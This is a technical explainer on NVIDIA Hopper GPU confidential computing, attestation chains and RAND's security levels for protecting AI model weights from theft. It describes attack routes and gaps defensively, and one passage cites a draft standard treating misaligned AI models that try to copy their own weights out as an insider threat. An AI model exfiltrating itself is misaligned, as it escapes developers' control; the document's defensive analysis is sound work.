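# GPU confidential computing and hardware roots of trust: how mature they are for protecting AI model weights

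## What hardware protection of model weights has to do

GPU confidential computing is a set of security features in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. The features let a company run a program on someone else's machine without the machine's owner being able to read the program's data, even during the computation. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of these chips, first offered the features on the H100, announced in 2022. Its early material addressed firms with regulated data, such as health records. AI developers also want the protection because it could keep a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, out of reach of whoever runs the servers.

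Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it or being subject to the developer's monitoring and usage rules. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, introduced the vocabulary that later work on the subject uses. It put training costs at a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but RAND thought the structure of the weights might reveal it.

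### Why ordinary encryption leaves a gap

A developer may rent a server in another company's data centre to run its trained model for customers. It routinely encrypts the weight files before sending them, so someone who taps the network or copies the server's disk gets nothing useful.

To answer a customer's question, the server needs the weights in readable form, because the GPU multiplies numbers derived from the customer's text by the weights for every token of the answer. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for models of this size. The server must therefore have the decryption key, and the readable weights stay in the GPU's memory for as long as the model runs. On an ordinary server, the host operating system and the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read the memory of everything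 they host. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an NVIDIA white paper, describes data in use as still at risk, although the industry had long protected data in motion and data at rest.

### The same server with a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or alter. On the developer's rented server, it would consist of a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host, and a GPU in confidential mode. Confidential computing means running a workload inside a TEE that has proved its state to the workload's owner. The proof matters as much as the isolation because the developer cannot see the machine, so a dishonest operator could start an ordinary server and claim it was protected.

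The proof starts from the hardware root of trust, a key and start-up code that the manufacturer fixes in the chip. The start-up code checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) before letting it run. The chip also records a measurement of the firmware and settings, which is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of them changes. In the last step, attestation, the chip signs a report of what it is and what it has measured, using a key whose certificates lead back to the manufacturer.

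Signature checks and attestation serve different purposes. An old firmware version with a known vulnerability still carries a valid signature, so the chip will start it. The attestation report lets the developer notice the old version and refuse to continue.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how to protect weights when the model owner does not trust the host. The weights arrive encrypted and stay encrypted while software inside the CVM requests the decryption key from a key broker, a service outside the server. The exchange includes a fresh random number so that the operator cannot replay an old report from before the system was compromised. The CPU and GPU supply signed evidence. A verifier checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and the measurements against a reference integrity manifest, the manufacturer's signed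 list of what a genuine, unmodified device should report. The broker releases the key into the protected memory only if everything matches. The weights then travel encrypted from the CVM to the GPU, which decrypts them inside its own package.

This protection still depends on the CPU and GPU designs, the firmware on both, the guest operating system, the program that runs the model, and the broker and its verifier all behaving correctly. Together, these components are called the trusted computing base (TCB). Confidential computing removes the host operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud company's staff from the TCB. This shifts some of the developer's trust from the cloud company to the chip suppliers, whose root of trust no software can check from outside.

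Confidential computing can protect users' data, the model itself, or both. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, hosts a white paper on "confidential inference" that covers all three cases. A service that hides customers' prompts from the cloud provider therefore doesn't necessarily protect the weights. Whether it does depends on who holds the keys and what software is allowed to run in the TEE.

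### Four kinds of attacker

A remote intruder who controls the host of a rented server can read ordinary memory, replace the operating system and copy the disk. A cloud administrator can legitimately do all of this and also has access to the small management computer on the motherboard of most data-centre servers. Nertney explains that it gives technicians a remote screen and keyboard, power control and firmware updates. Confidential computing is designed to protect against both attackers. NVIDIA treats the host operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted, and claims that memory inspection, disk scraping and administrative debugging tools will not expose the workload. Either attacker can still shut the machine down, which NVIDIA leaves out of scope, but this is tolerable for a developer worried about theft.

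Sources differ on whether current GPUs protect against an attacker with physical access. Nertney's white paper lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats that the H100 should resist. Its example is an interposer, a device placed on the link between CPU and GPU, or on the CPU's memory, to record the traffic. The paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope but does not say where the basic ones end. RAND cites the same white paper when it states that current GPU implementations do not include protections against physical attacks. Both positions are defensible, because encrypting the traffic on a link defeats an interposer there but does not stop someone who attacks the chip that holds the key. A developer choosing a facility to rent space in should probably rely on RAND's statement, since a capable thief will not use only basic attacks.

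Confidential computing cannot stop an attacker who is already inside the trusted boundary. That attacker might be an engineer at the developer who is entitled to approve code for the TEE, a customer whose carefully written prompt triggers a flaw in the software that runs the model, or the model itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats misaligned or compromised AI models that try to copy themselves out as a distinct form of insider threat, though its first draft contains no measures specific to that threat.

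Attestation checks whether the fingerprint of the running software matches that of the approved software. If the approved software has a vulnerability, or a malicious insider wrote it, the fingerprints still match and the broker releases the key. NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the things its architecture does not cover. Memory encryption that keeps the host out also blocks any monitoring tool on the host that might have detected suspicious activity.

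The distinction between outside and inside attackers is also imperfect. Thiergart and colleagues describe "composition attacks", in which a compromised host arranges permitted GPU operations, each harmless alone, so that together they leak data. They write that current implementations have no mechanism against this. They suggest either firmware that checks the sequence of operations, which a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC demonstrates, or larger fused operations verified as a whole.

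Someone, possibly a paying customer, can also copy a model through its public interface. In distillation, the copier trains a new model on the old one's answers. In extraction, the copier tries to reconstruct the weights from those answers. A TEE prevents neither, because it is designed to let answers out. RAND lists both among its 38 ways of stealing weights, and most of its experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible such AI-specific attacks were. The defences it suggests work outside the TEE, by limiting queries per account, watching for suspicious patterns and making small random changes to the outputs.

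### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty people from AI companies, the security industry and government. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. In the table's last column, an "independent layer" is a defence that should hold even if every other defence has failed.

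| Level | Attackers that the system can likely thwart | Main protection for the weights | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs; untargeted mass attacks | Encryption in storage and on untrusted networks | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Stronger encryption; keys in a management system | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Access through interfaces that resist copying | 2 |
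| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level groups | Confidential computing "when available"; hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, or sealed devices that never release the weights | 8 |

Thiergart and colleagues picture the attackers at SL5 as something like 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations. Its experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. SL4 and SL5 are therefore better read as informed judgements than as measured strengths, and RAND says they are not a compliance standard.

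RAND reports overwhelming agreement among experts on only two points, confidential computing and the importance of sound basic security infrastructure. It called confidential computing a major improvement if done correctly, and feasible in the near term, but not production-ready as of mid-2024. To meet RAND's conditions for doing it correctly, the trusted execution environment (TEE) must withstand physical attack. The weights must be encrypted with a key that the TEE generates and that exists only inside it. The TEE must also run only audited, signed code that outputs only the model's response.

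The key also has to be protected outside the server, because the key-broker arrangement keeps a copy there by design. A thief who breaks into the broker needs only the encrypted files, which the operator of the rented server already has, to recover the weights without attacking the GPU. A thief can also bypass the GPU by stealing any other copy of the weights that the developer keeps under weaker protection.

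For SL5, RAND called for more than a GPU with a confidential mode. One of its two options is a sealed, tamperproof device that permanently stores the weights and permits only running the model and limited fine-tuning, with these limits enforced in hardware. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and said that even one like this would not prevent abuse of the public interface. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, inferred from the report that hardware of this kind could take five years.

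RAND revised the document in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgements, correct formatting and expand the appendix on attack methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same levels to research know-how, which is harder to protect because it is also in people's heads, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes not from RAND but from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI developers. It is a preliminary draft, but it specifies what the chips have to do in more detail than RAND did.

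### Five tests for reliance at frontier scale

A frontier model runs on many GPUs and serves customers around the clock, so a demonstration on one chip is only weak evidence that a protection will work in deployment. Developers can rely on hardware protection at that scale only if it passes five tests.

The operator must not be able to forge an attestation report, borrow a genuine one from another machine or reuse an old one, and the developer must be able to check the report without trusting the operator. If a bad report is accepted, the broker sends the key to the wrong machine, where the other protections don't apply. Thiergart and colleagues call for the manufacturer to embed identity keys in the chip and for checks to continue after start-up.

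The firmware has to be trustworthy because attestation relies on it. A signature shows who issued the code, but not whether the code is any good. RAND wanted source-code audits of all hardware on devices at SL4, and in 2024 it named GPUs and network cards as a particularly large gap. This matters because, according to the SL5 draft, someone who can modify the firmware can turn off memory isolation, attestation and the encrypted data paths together.

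The hardware has to resist someone with physical access. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection wherever the data is readable, including the compute cores and the accelerator's memory, and note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Guards and locked rooms can partly compensate. But if the guards work for the cloud company, the developer has to trust that company again, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. Weak tamper protection matters much less in a building that the developer controls.

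Protection has to cover every chip and link the model uses. RAND estimated that frontier models had terabytes of weights and expected them to grow. Models that large have to be split across GPUs that constantly exchange data over fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and often across a wider network between servers. An eavesdropper could intercept data on any unencrypted cable along that path. The SL5 draft therefore requires encryption on all chip-to-chip connections.

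The burden on the developer has to be acceptable, but neither RAND nor the SL5 draft gives a figure for this. A reasonable standard is that the developer would leave the protection on for all its traffic, despite the lost speed, extra hardware and engineering time. The protection can also be inconvenient. For example, the H100's full confidential mode disables the performance counters that engineers use to tune their programs, because an attacker could infer information from them. RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that seemed likely to reduce productivity and collaboration the most.

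## Hopper, 2022 to 2024: the first GPU with a confidential mode

The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation of chips. Its confidential mode builds on firmware protections that NVIDIA had been adding since the V100, from the earlier Volta generation. According to Nertney, the V100 checked that nobody had corrupted or altered its firmware. With the T4, from the Turing generation, NVIDIA began encrypting the firmware so that attackers could not easily search it for vulnerabilities. In the Ampere generation, a separate microcontroller also checked whether NVIDIA had revoked the firmware.

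These measures protected the firmware, but the hypervisor still had full access to the GPU's memory, as Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explained in *Hopper Confidential Computing* (2023), a conference talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft.

Volos, Vaswani and Bruno had already proposed, in *Graviton* (2018), a GPU that would run programs in isolation from the operating system, the hypervisor and even the GPU's own driver (the software through which a computer controls the GPU). They built it on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs but had to emulate the new hardware features. As Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the H100 by IBM Research and Ohio State University, outsiders cannot modify NVIDIA's proprietary chips. Graviton slowed programs by 17 to 33 percent, mainly because encrypting and decrypting traffic to and from the GPU took time.

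NVIDIA and Microsoft first tried a partial version in spring 2022, when they opened a limited preview on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It used an A100 GPU feature called Ampere Protected Memory. Its shortcomings, according to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, were that the GPU could attest only part of its state and that the workload ran in a virtual machine with a verified start-up rather than in a CVM.

### From announcement to general availability

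NVIDIA announced the H100 on 22 March 2022 and said in its press release, *The New Engine for World’s AI Infrastructure* (2022), that the chip would be available from the third quarter. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, says in *Nvidia Hopper H100* that the chip reached the market in late 2022 and that the first software support for its confidential mode came in July 2023. By those dates, customers had the chip for about half a year before they could use the mode.

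The July 2023 software was an early-access release included in an update to CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. Nertney warned that early releases might not support everything his white paper described, and advised developers to use them only with representative data and code. A developer who followed that advice would not have loaded valuable weights.

Hopper's confidential mode became generally available on 23 February 2024, according to the version history in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). It required CUDA 12.4. NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* page dates the public announcement to 25 April. Customers therefore waited 23 months after the chip's launch for a supported confidential mode, so a later chip's launch date is a poor guide to when developers can use its security features.

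### The fused key and the start-up sequence

NVIDIA gives each H100 an identity in the factory by burning a unique private key into fuses on the chip and issuing a certificate for the matching public key. Nertney states that NVIDIA destroys all copies of the private key during manufacture. Customers have to take this on trust, and anyone who obtained a copy could impersonate that GPU.

The server's operator chooses whether the GPU starts in confidential mode, even though the design treats the operator as untrusted. The operator writes the setting to a small memory chip attached to the GPU and then resets the GPU. During the reset, firmware erases the GPU's memory and registers and sets up a firewall. It opens the PCIe link, which connects the GPU to the CPU, only after these steps. The attestation report records which mode the GPU is in.

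The H100 has a third mode, called DevTools, for engineers who need the performance counters. NVIDIA's descriptions of it conflict. Nertney writes that encryption stays on, while Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list the confidential-computing protections as off. A developer should assume the protections are off and withhold the weights from any GPU that reports this mode.

Gu and colleagues reconstructed the rest of the start-up sequence from NVIDIA's patents, its open-source driver code and experiments on a server with eight H100s. Three small processors inside the GPU do most of the security work:

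- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Its permanent start-up code checks the signature on its firmware. On servers with an external root-of-trust chip, that chip checks the firmware as well.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's resources and handles the GPU's side of the encrypted session with the driver.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) is specific to the confidential mode. According to the patents, it sets up the protected memory, produces the attestation report and is the only component that can read the fused key.

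The driver supplies the GSP's firmware at each start. It places the files in ordinary memory, where the host can alter them, and sends the FSP their address with the hashes and signatures. The FSP copies the first piece into the GPU, checks NVIDIA's signature on it and lets it run. That piece then copies the main firmware into GPU memory and checks it. Because each check applies to the GPU's own copy, the host cannot swap the firmware after the check.

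During this secure boot, the GPU also takes the measurements for its attestation report, a process called measured boot. The report can hold up to 64 measurements, which cover fuse settings, firmware, the state of the firewall and whether debugging is on. The GPU derives the report's signing key from its fused secret and some of the firmware measurements, so different firmware would produce a different key. The driver blocks programs from using the GPU until a verifier has accepted the report.

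Outsiders still do not know exactly which processor does what. NVIDIA and Microsoft said in their talk that the FSP sets up the confidential mode and handles attestation, but in the patents SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant to security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer, who has to trust both anyway, but an auditor would need to know which firmware protects the fused key.

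### Session keys and the firewall

When the driver loads inside the CVM, it opens a session with the GSP using SPDM, the industry protocol for proving a device's identity and setting up an encrypted session with the host. The two sides perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each sends the other a value calculated from a secret number, then combines the value it receives with its own secret number. Both get the same result, which an eavesdropper who saw both values could not feasibly calculate.

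The exchange creates a shared secret, but the GPU's certificate and attestation report are needed to prove what is at the other end.

The driver and the GPU use the shared secret to derive a separate key for each channel between them. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, the parts of the GPU that move data in and out. Each of the eight copy engines has four keys, one for each direction of the operating system's traffic and one for each direction of the application's.

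The GPU accepts only one driver session each time it starts. When the driver exits, the GPU locks itself until a reset erases the session's keys and the GPU's memory. The next customer to rent the machine therefore can't recover the previous customer's weights from it.

The firewall stops the host from reading the GPU's memory directly over PCIe. The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and leaves a small part unprotected for exchanging encrypted data. Neither the CPU nor another GPU can access the protected region. The compute engines, which do the model's arithmetic, cannot read or write outside it. Only the copy engines can move data across the boundary, and the hardware makes them encrypt whatever leaves. A faulty program on the GPU therefore cannot simply write unencrypted weights where the host could read them. NVIDIA also disables JTAG, a standard debugging connection,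 in confidential mode.

The firewall also has to cover the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings. Gu and colleagues tested this by acting as a hostile administrator. They read the whole 16-megabyte address range through which the host accesses the registers, four bytes at a time, in both modes.

In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned data. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent returned zero, and only 1,042 locations still returned data. The filter works, at least for reads. But NVIDIA does not publish what those locations contain, so the researchers could not tell whether they are harmless. They asked NVIDIA to explain what the registers do and why the host needs them.

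### The bounce buffer

A GPU in an ordinary server can fetch data directly from the computer's main memory. It cannot do this with a CVM's private memory, because the CPU blocks every outside device from it. The driver and the GPU instead pass encrypted data through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory. The host can read everything in the buffer, so only the encryption protects the data.

NVIDIA uses AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, a standard method that hides data and detects changes to it. The sender uses the key and an initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit number that changes with every message, to generate a stream of random-looking bits. It then combines that stream with the data. Sending the same weights twice therefore produces two different encrypted messages. The sender must never reuse an IV with the same key, because an eavesdropper could then cancel out the stream and learn how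 the two messages differ.

AES-GCM also attaches a tag calculated from the key, the IV and the encrypted message. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two differ, which detects any tampering in transit. The sender and receiver each count messages and derive the IV from that count. If the host records a message and resends it later, the receiver's count has advanced, so the tags no longer match.

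The encryption hides the content but not all signs of activity. Gu and colleagues intercepted the driver's commands to the GSP and found that the driver encrypts the commands but leaves most of the accompanying metadata readable. An attacker on the host could track the progress of commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. Large transfers also took measurably longer than small ones, so the host could estimate their size. A thief could use these leaks to learn something about when the model loads and how big it is, but not to recover the weights.

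A bigger uncertainty is the path that applications use for their own data, which would normally include the weights. That path runs through CUDA components whose source code NVIDIA does not publish, so Gu and colleagues rated its confidentiality and integrity as unknown. They found no flaw there, but users have to trust NVIDIA that a server's weights are properly encrypted when they cross the link.

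### One block of weights, from disk to GPU memory

Suppose a developer rents a server with an H100, and the key broker has checked the machine and released the decryption key to the CVM. The table shows what happens to one block of the weight file as the server loads the model.

| Where the block is | State of the block | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Server's disk | Encrypted with the developer's file key | Only holders of the file key; the host can copy the encrypted file |
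| CVM's private memory | Decrypted for software in the CVM; the CPU encrypts what it writes to the memory chips | The guest operating system, the NVIDIA driver and the program that runs the model |
| Bounce buffer | Encrypted again, with a session key | Only the driver and the GPU; the host sees encrypted data |
| PCIe link | Still encrypted with the session key | Only the driver and the GPU; an interposer records encrypted data |
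| Copy engine in the GPU | Decrypted, after the tag has passed its check | The GPU's own hardware |
| Protected region of HBM | Unencrypted | Programs that the CVM runs on the GPU; the GPU's trusted engines; anyone able to probe inside the package |

The GPU never receives the developer's file key, so the CPU must decrypt the block and re-encrypt it. For a short time, all the software in the CVM can read the weights. The program that loads them should erase its copy after the transfer, or the weights will stay exposed in two places instead of one.

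The GPU returns a customer's answer by the same route in reverse. A copy engine encrypts the answer and writes it to the bounce buffer, and the driver decrypts it inside the CVM. The weights don't need to be copied back, but the hardware doesn't prevent it. Software that controls the CVM can make a copy engine send back any part of the protected region, and the driver holds the key to decrypt it.

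### Unencrypted weights in high-bandwidth memory

While a model runs, its weights sit in the H100's 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is inside the GPU's package. NVIDIA does not encrypt this memory. Nertney justifies this by saying that HBM is secure against common physical attack tools such as interposers.

A CPU's main memory is more exposed than the H100's HBM because it usually sits in removable modules, and an attacker can fit an interposer between a module and its socket. The CPU therefore has to encrypt what it writes there. The connections between the H100 and its HBM are inside the package and have no socket. Leaving the HBM unencrypted also lets the GPU read the weights as fast in confidential mode as in ordinary mode.

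To read the HBM, an attacker would have to open the package and reach the wiring inside while the weights were in memory. Switching the GPU off first would not help, because HBM loses its contents without power and the GPU erases it at the next start. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and they class it among the sophisticated physical attacks that NVIDIA's threat model excludes.

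How reassuring this is depends on the attacker. A criminal who gets hold of one server might have only one attempt. A state could buy H100s to practise on, and if it controlled the data centre, it could ruin several GPUs before one attempt worked. Attestation might not reveal the tampering, because the measurements that Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list cover fuses, firmware and settings, but not the physical condition of the package. Confidence in the H100's protection against such an attacker rests on an engineering judgement about how hard the package is to probe, which none of the published sources backs with a test.

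### Why the GPU depends on the CPU

The H100 cannot provide a confidential environment by itself. NVIDIA kept the GPU's driver in the TCB, which Volos and colleagues had wanted to avoid. The driver therefore needs somewhere to run where the host cannot read or alter it, and only the CPU can provide that.

NVIDIA chose CVMs over older CPU protections such as Intel's SGX, which isolate a single program. A program inside SGX cannot call the operating system or its drivers, and developers have to rewrite their software or add a special layer. A CVM protects a whole virtual machine, including the driver, so existing CUDA programs can run with few or no changes. The disadvantage is a larger TCB, because a complete guest operating system has access to the weights.

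The CVM may be an easier target than the GPU. It handles the readable weights while they load, holds the session keys and has full control over the GPU's configuration. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection. They cite a series of published flaws in both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, the two technologies that NVIDIA's software supports. AMD and Intel fix such flaws with updates to firmware and microcode (low-level code inside the CPU), which someone has to install promptly. A developer who rents an H100 therefore has to trust the CPU maker as well as NVIDIA, and check that the CPU's updates are as current as the GPU's.

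At first, the dependence also limited where customers could use the confidential mode. In its early-access announcement, NVIDIA listed two generations of AMD server CPUs, Milan and Genoa. Intel had enabled TDX on its Sapphire Rapids CPUs only for selected customers.

By general availability, NVIDIA had added support for Intel's next CPU generation, Emerald Rapids, but both makers' CPUs still needed modified versions of Linux. Nertney had also named Arm's confidential-computing technology as an option in 2023, but it was not on the list at general availability. Support in standard software took longer still. Ubuntu's *Run Confidential AI Workloads on NVIDIA® H100 Tensor Core GPU*, written for version 25.04, describes using an H100 with Intel TDX as a technology preview.

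NVIDIA's stated CPU requirements have also shifted. In 2023, Nertney required SEV-SNP on AMD machines. Nertney and Mandakolathur require only SEV, the basic memory encryption, and recommend SEV-SNP to protect against attacks on memory integrity. A developer protecting weights should treat SEV-SNP as a requirement, because the driver in the CVM enforces much of the GPU's security and a hypervisor able to tamper with the CVM's memory could interfere with the driver.

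### What the first release did not offer

In the release notes for general availability, NVIDIA (2024) presented the confidential mode as a way to protect models and weights during processing. The notes also list a number of limits:

- **One GPU per virtual machine.** Assigning several GPUs to one CVM would produce undefined behaviour.
- **No key rotation.** The software could not replace a session key while the CVM was running. The only way to get new keys was to shut the CVM down and start it again.
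- **Crashes when IVs ran out.** If a copy engine used up its supply of IVs, transfers failed and the application crashed. Again, the remedy was to restart the CVM.
- **No pinned host memory.** Programs often reserve main memory that the GPU can read directly, which speeds up transfers. The CPU's isolation rules this out, so some NVIDIA libraries and sample programs did not work.
- **No debugging or graphics.** Engineers could measure a program's performance in DevTools mode but could not step through it with a debugger.
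- **At most 18 CUDA contexts at once.** A context is the working environment that a program opens on the GPU. The limit arose because the number of secure copy-engine channels is fixed.

The missing key rotation contradicts Nertney's July 2023 white paper, which stated that NVIDIA's software rotated keys automatically. NVIDIA explained in the release notes that an attacker with administrator or physical access could collect encrypted traffic and try to break the encryption or the key. AES-GCM weakens as one key encrypts more data, and NVIDIA promised confidentiality only up to the limits in the US government standard for AES-GCM.

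This is probably manageable for a service that loads its weights once and then exchanges short texts with customers. Training moves far more data between CPU and GPU, so it would reach the limits sooner.

The restriction to one GPU mattered much more for frontier models. At two bytes per weight, an H100's 80 gigabytes hold at most 40 billion weights, with no room left for customers' conversations. A model with one terabyte of weights would fill more than twelve H100s. In mid-2024, a few months after NVIDIA announced general availability, RAND judged that confidential computing was not ready for production. These positions don't conflict, because NVIDIA's product worked for small models and RAND was considering the largest ones.

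Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described two features that NVIDIA had intended to offer but that were not part of the February 2024 release. One was a CVM with several H100s that exchange encrypted data over NVLink, and the other was a way for several customers to share one GPU confidentially. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) still listed Hopper's full confidential mode for one GPU at a time and offered a separate mode, Protected PCIe, for servers with eight GPUs.

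## Attestation from 2023 on: how a GPU proves its identity and state

The H100 measures its firmware and settings as it starts, but these measurements provide protection only when someone outside the machine checks them. NVIDIA opened online services for checking them in 2023, alongside the first software for the confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Releases* dates its service for checking certificates to 29 July 2023. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which checks whole attestation reports, was in early access later that year.

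### One verification, step by step

Suppose a developer has sent encrypted weights to a rented server with one H100. In NVIDIA's reference design, an attestation agent running inside the CVM requests the decryption key from the developer's key broker. The broker sends back a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The driver passes the nonce to the GPU, which includes it in its signed report so that the server's operator cannot reuse an old report.

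Only the party that chose a nonce can use it to confirm that an attestation report is fresh. Intel's documentation for its attestation service, Trust Authority, describes a GPU-only check in which the client software generates the nonce (Intel, 2026). A broker that relied on this check alone could not rule out that the report was old.

The verifier next checks that the GPU is genuine, using a chain of certificates. Each certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. Gu and colleagues intercepted the certificates on their H100 and found five in the chain. The GPU supplies two, one for the attestation key that signs its reports and one for the identity key fused into the chip. The driver supplies the other three, which lead from the chip's identity up to NVIDIA's root certificate.

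The root certificate is self-signed, so anyone can make one that looks similar. The verifier therefore discards the driver's copy and uses one it already holds. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the driver could create a root certificate, issue certificates for a GPU that existed only in software, and sign whatever measurements the broker required.

A genuine certificate can still be unsafe to accept, for example because someone has extracted the GPU's key. NVIDIA can revoke such a certificate, and the verifier checks the status of each certificate in the chain with NVIDIA's server. Without this check, a thief could keep using a key that NVIDIA already knew was stolen.

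The revocation check also has weaknesses. The host controls the server's network connection and could block the request or replay an old response. The verifier should therefore treat a missing response as a failure and include a fresh nonce in each request. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* lists the nonce as optional. The software can also cache responses to save time. According to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* documentation, a cached response remains in use until its next scheduled update or a shorter limit set by the user, so a newly revoked key would pass until then.

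Once the certificate chain has passed, the verifier requests the report and checks its signature and nonce. The report lists the versions of the GPU's driver and VBIOS (the firmware stored on the GPU board). The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference integrity manifest (RIM) for each, checks NVIDIA's signature on both manifests, and compares the report's measurements with the permitted values. Without this comparison, the operator could run altered firmware or leave debugging on. The verifier checks the manifests' signatures because someone who controlled the network could otherwise supply a false manifest that listed the altered firmware as correct.

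The verifier chooses the manifest for the version the GPU reports, so an old version matches its own old manifest. A match therefore shows that the firmware is an unmodified NVIDIA release, not that it is up to date. NVIDIA can withdraw a version by revoking its manifest's certificate. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users who see a revoked status to switch to an unrevoked version. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which produces a separate warning, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. The developer's policy should set minimum versions and specify how to handle warnings, instead of checking only for an overall pass.

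A mismatch can have a harmless cause. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by burning fuses that permanently disable faulty memory channels. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and drivers older than r550.127.05 fail to recognise the change as legitimate. NVIDIA published an advisory that customers can show their security teams to explain the failures. A dishonest operator could use the same explanation for a real compromise, so a developer would do better to require r550.127.05 or later than to grant exceptions.

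### Why the CPU must send its own report

NVIDIA's attestation does not check the GPU driver, which runs on the CPU. Despite its name, the "driver manifest" covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* A developer in the same thread reported that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver.

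An altered driver could give its session keys to the host, while the GPU continued to send perfect reports.

The CPU's report fills this gap. With Intel TDX, it contains measurements of the CVM's initial contents and of software that loads later, and it shows whether the CVM is in debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its private memory. The developer has to know which measurements to expect for the approved operating system, driver and model-serving program. NVIDIA's manifests cannot supply them because each developer builds a different CVM.

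After both reports pass, the broker has to deliver the weight key to the CVM it checked. The CVM can create a new key pair and keep the private key in its protected memory. A TDX report has 64 bytes for data the CVM chooses, enough for a hash of the public key. The broker encrypts the weight key with that public key, so only this CVM can decrypt it. Without this hash in the report, the host could substitute its own public key and receive the weight key.

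The operator must not control the broker. NVIDIA requires Trustee, an open-source broker that can send GPU evidence to NRAS, to run in a trusted environment.

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, which avoids delaying each customer's request. A server attested only at start-up and left running for months would keep its key even if NVIDIA revoked its firmware in the second week. *Seamless Attestation*, a 2023 description of a joint Intel and NVIDIA design by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues from the two companies, allows for periodic checks while the workload runs. A developer protecting valuable weights should probably use these checks, although they cannot recover weights that someone has already copied.

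### Who runs the checks, and who must be trusted

A developer can have NVIDIA check the GPU's attestation, check it locally, or use a service that combines the CPU and GPU results. NVIDIA also offers Trust Outpost, a version that customers run on their own premises.

| Arrangement | Who checks the GPU report | What still comes from NVIDIA | Whom the developer must trust, apart from the chip makers |
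|---|---|---|---|
| NRAS | NVIDIA's online service | Certificates, manifests, revocation answers and the verdict | NVIDIA as operator of the service |
| Local verifier | Software on a machine that the user chooses | Certificates, manifests and revocation answers | Whoever controls that machine |
| Trust Outpost | An installation on the customer's premises | The same data, which the installation stores locally | Whoever runs the installation |
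| Intel Trust Authority | NRAS, or optionally a local verifier that Intel's service uses | The verdict, or only the data needed to reach one | Intel as operator of its service; NVIDIA as well if NRAS does the check |

NRAS returns a token, a short signed statement of the results, which the broker can check without examining the raw report. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service states that the service runs in its own attested enclave and that NVIDIA collects IP addresses and the GPUs' unique identities. NVIDIA could therefore learn roughly how many protected GPUs a developer uses and where, which some developers may not want to reveal.

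NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates its remote service "highest" for security and the local verifier "high". That ranking is debatable, because a developer who runs the local verifier on its own machine no longer has to trust a verdict from NVIDIA's servers. But NVIDIA still signs the manifests and the certificates, so a dishonest or compromised NVIDIA could make a bad GPU pass in either case. With the remote service, though, customers cannot misconfigure the comparison or forget to update it.

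The local verifier is safe only if the server's operator cannot alter it. When it runs inside the CVM, as it did in Gu and colleagues' tests, the CPU report must cover the verifier too. If the verifier is unmeasured, a remote broker that receives only a "passed" result cannot tell whether the GPU really passed.

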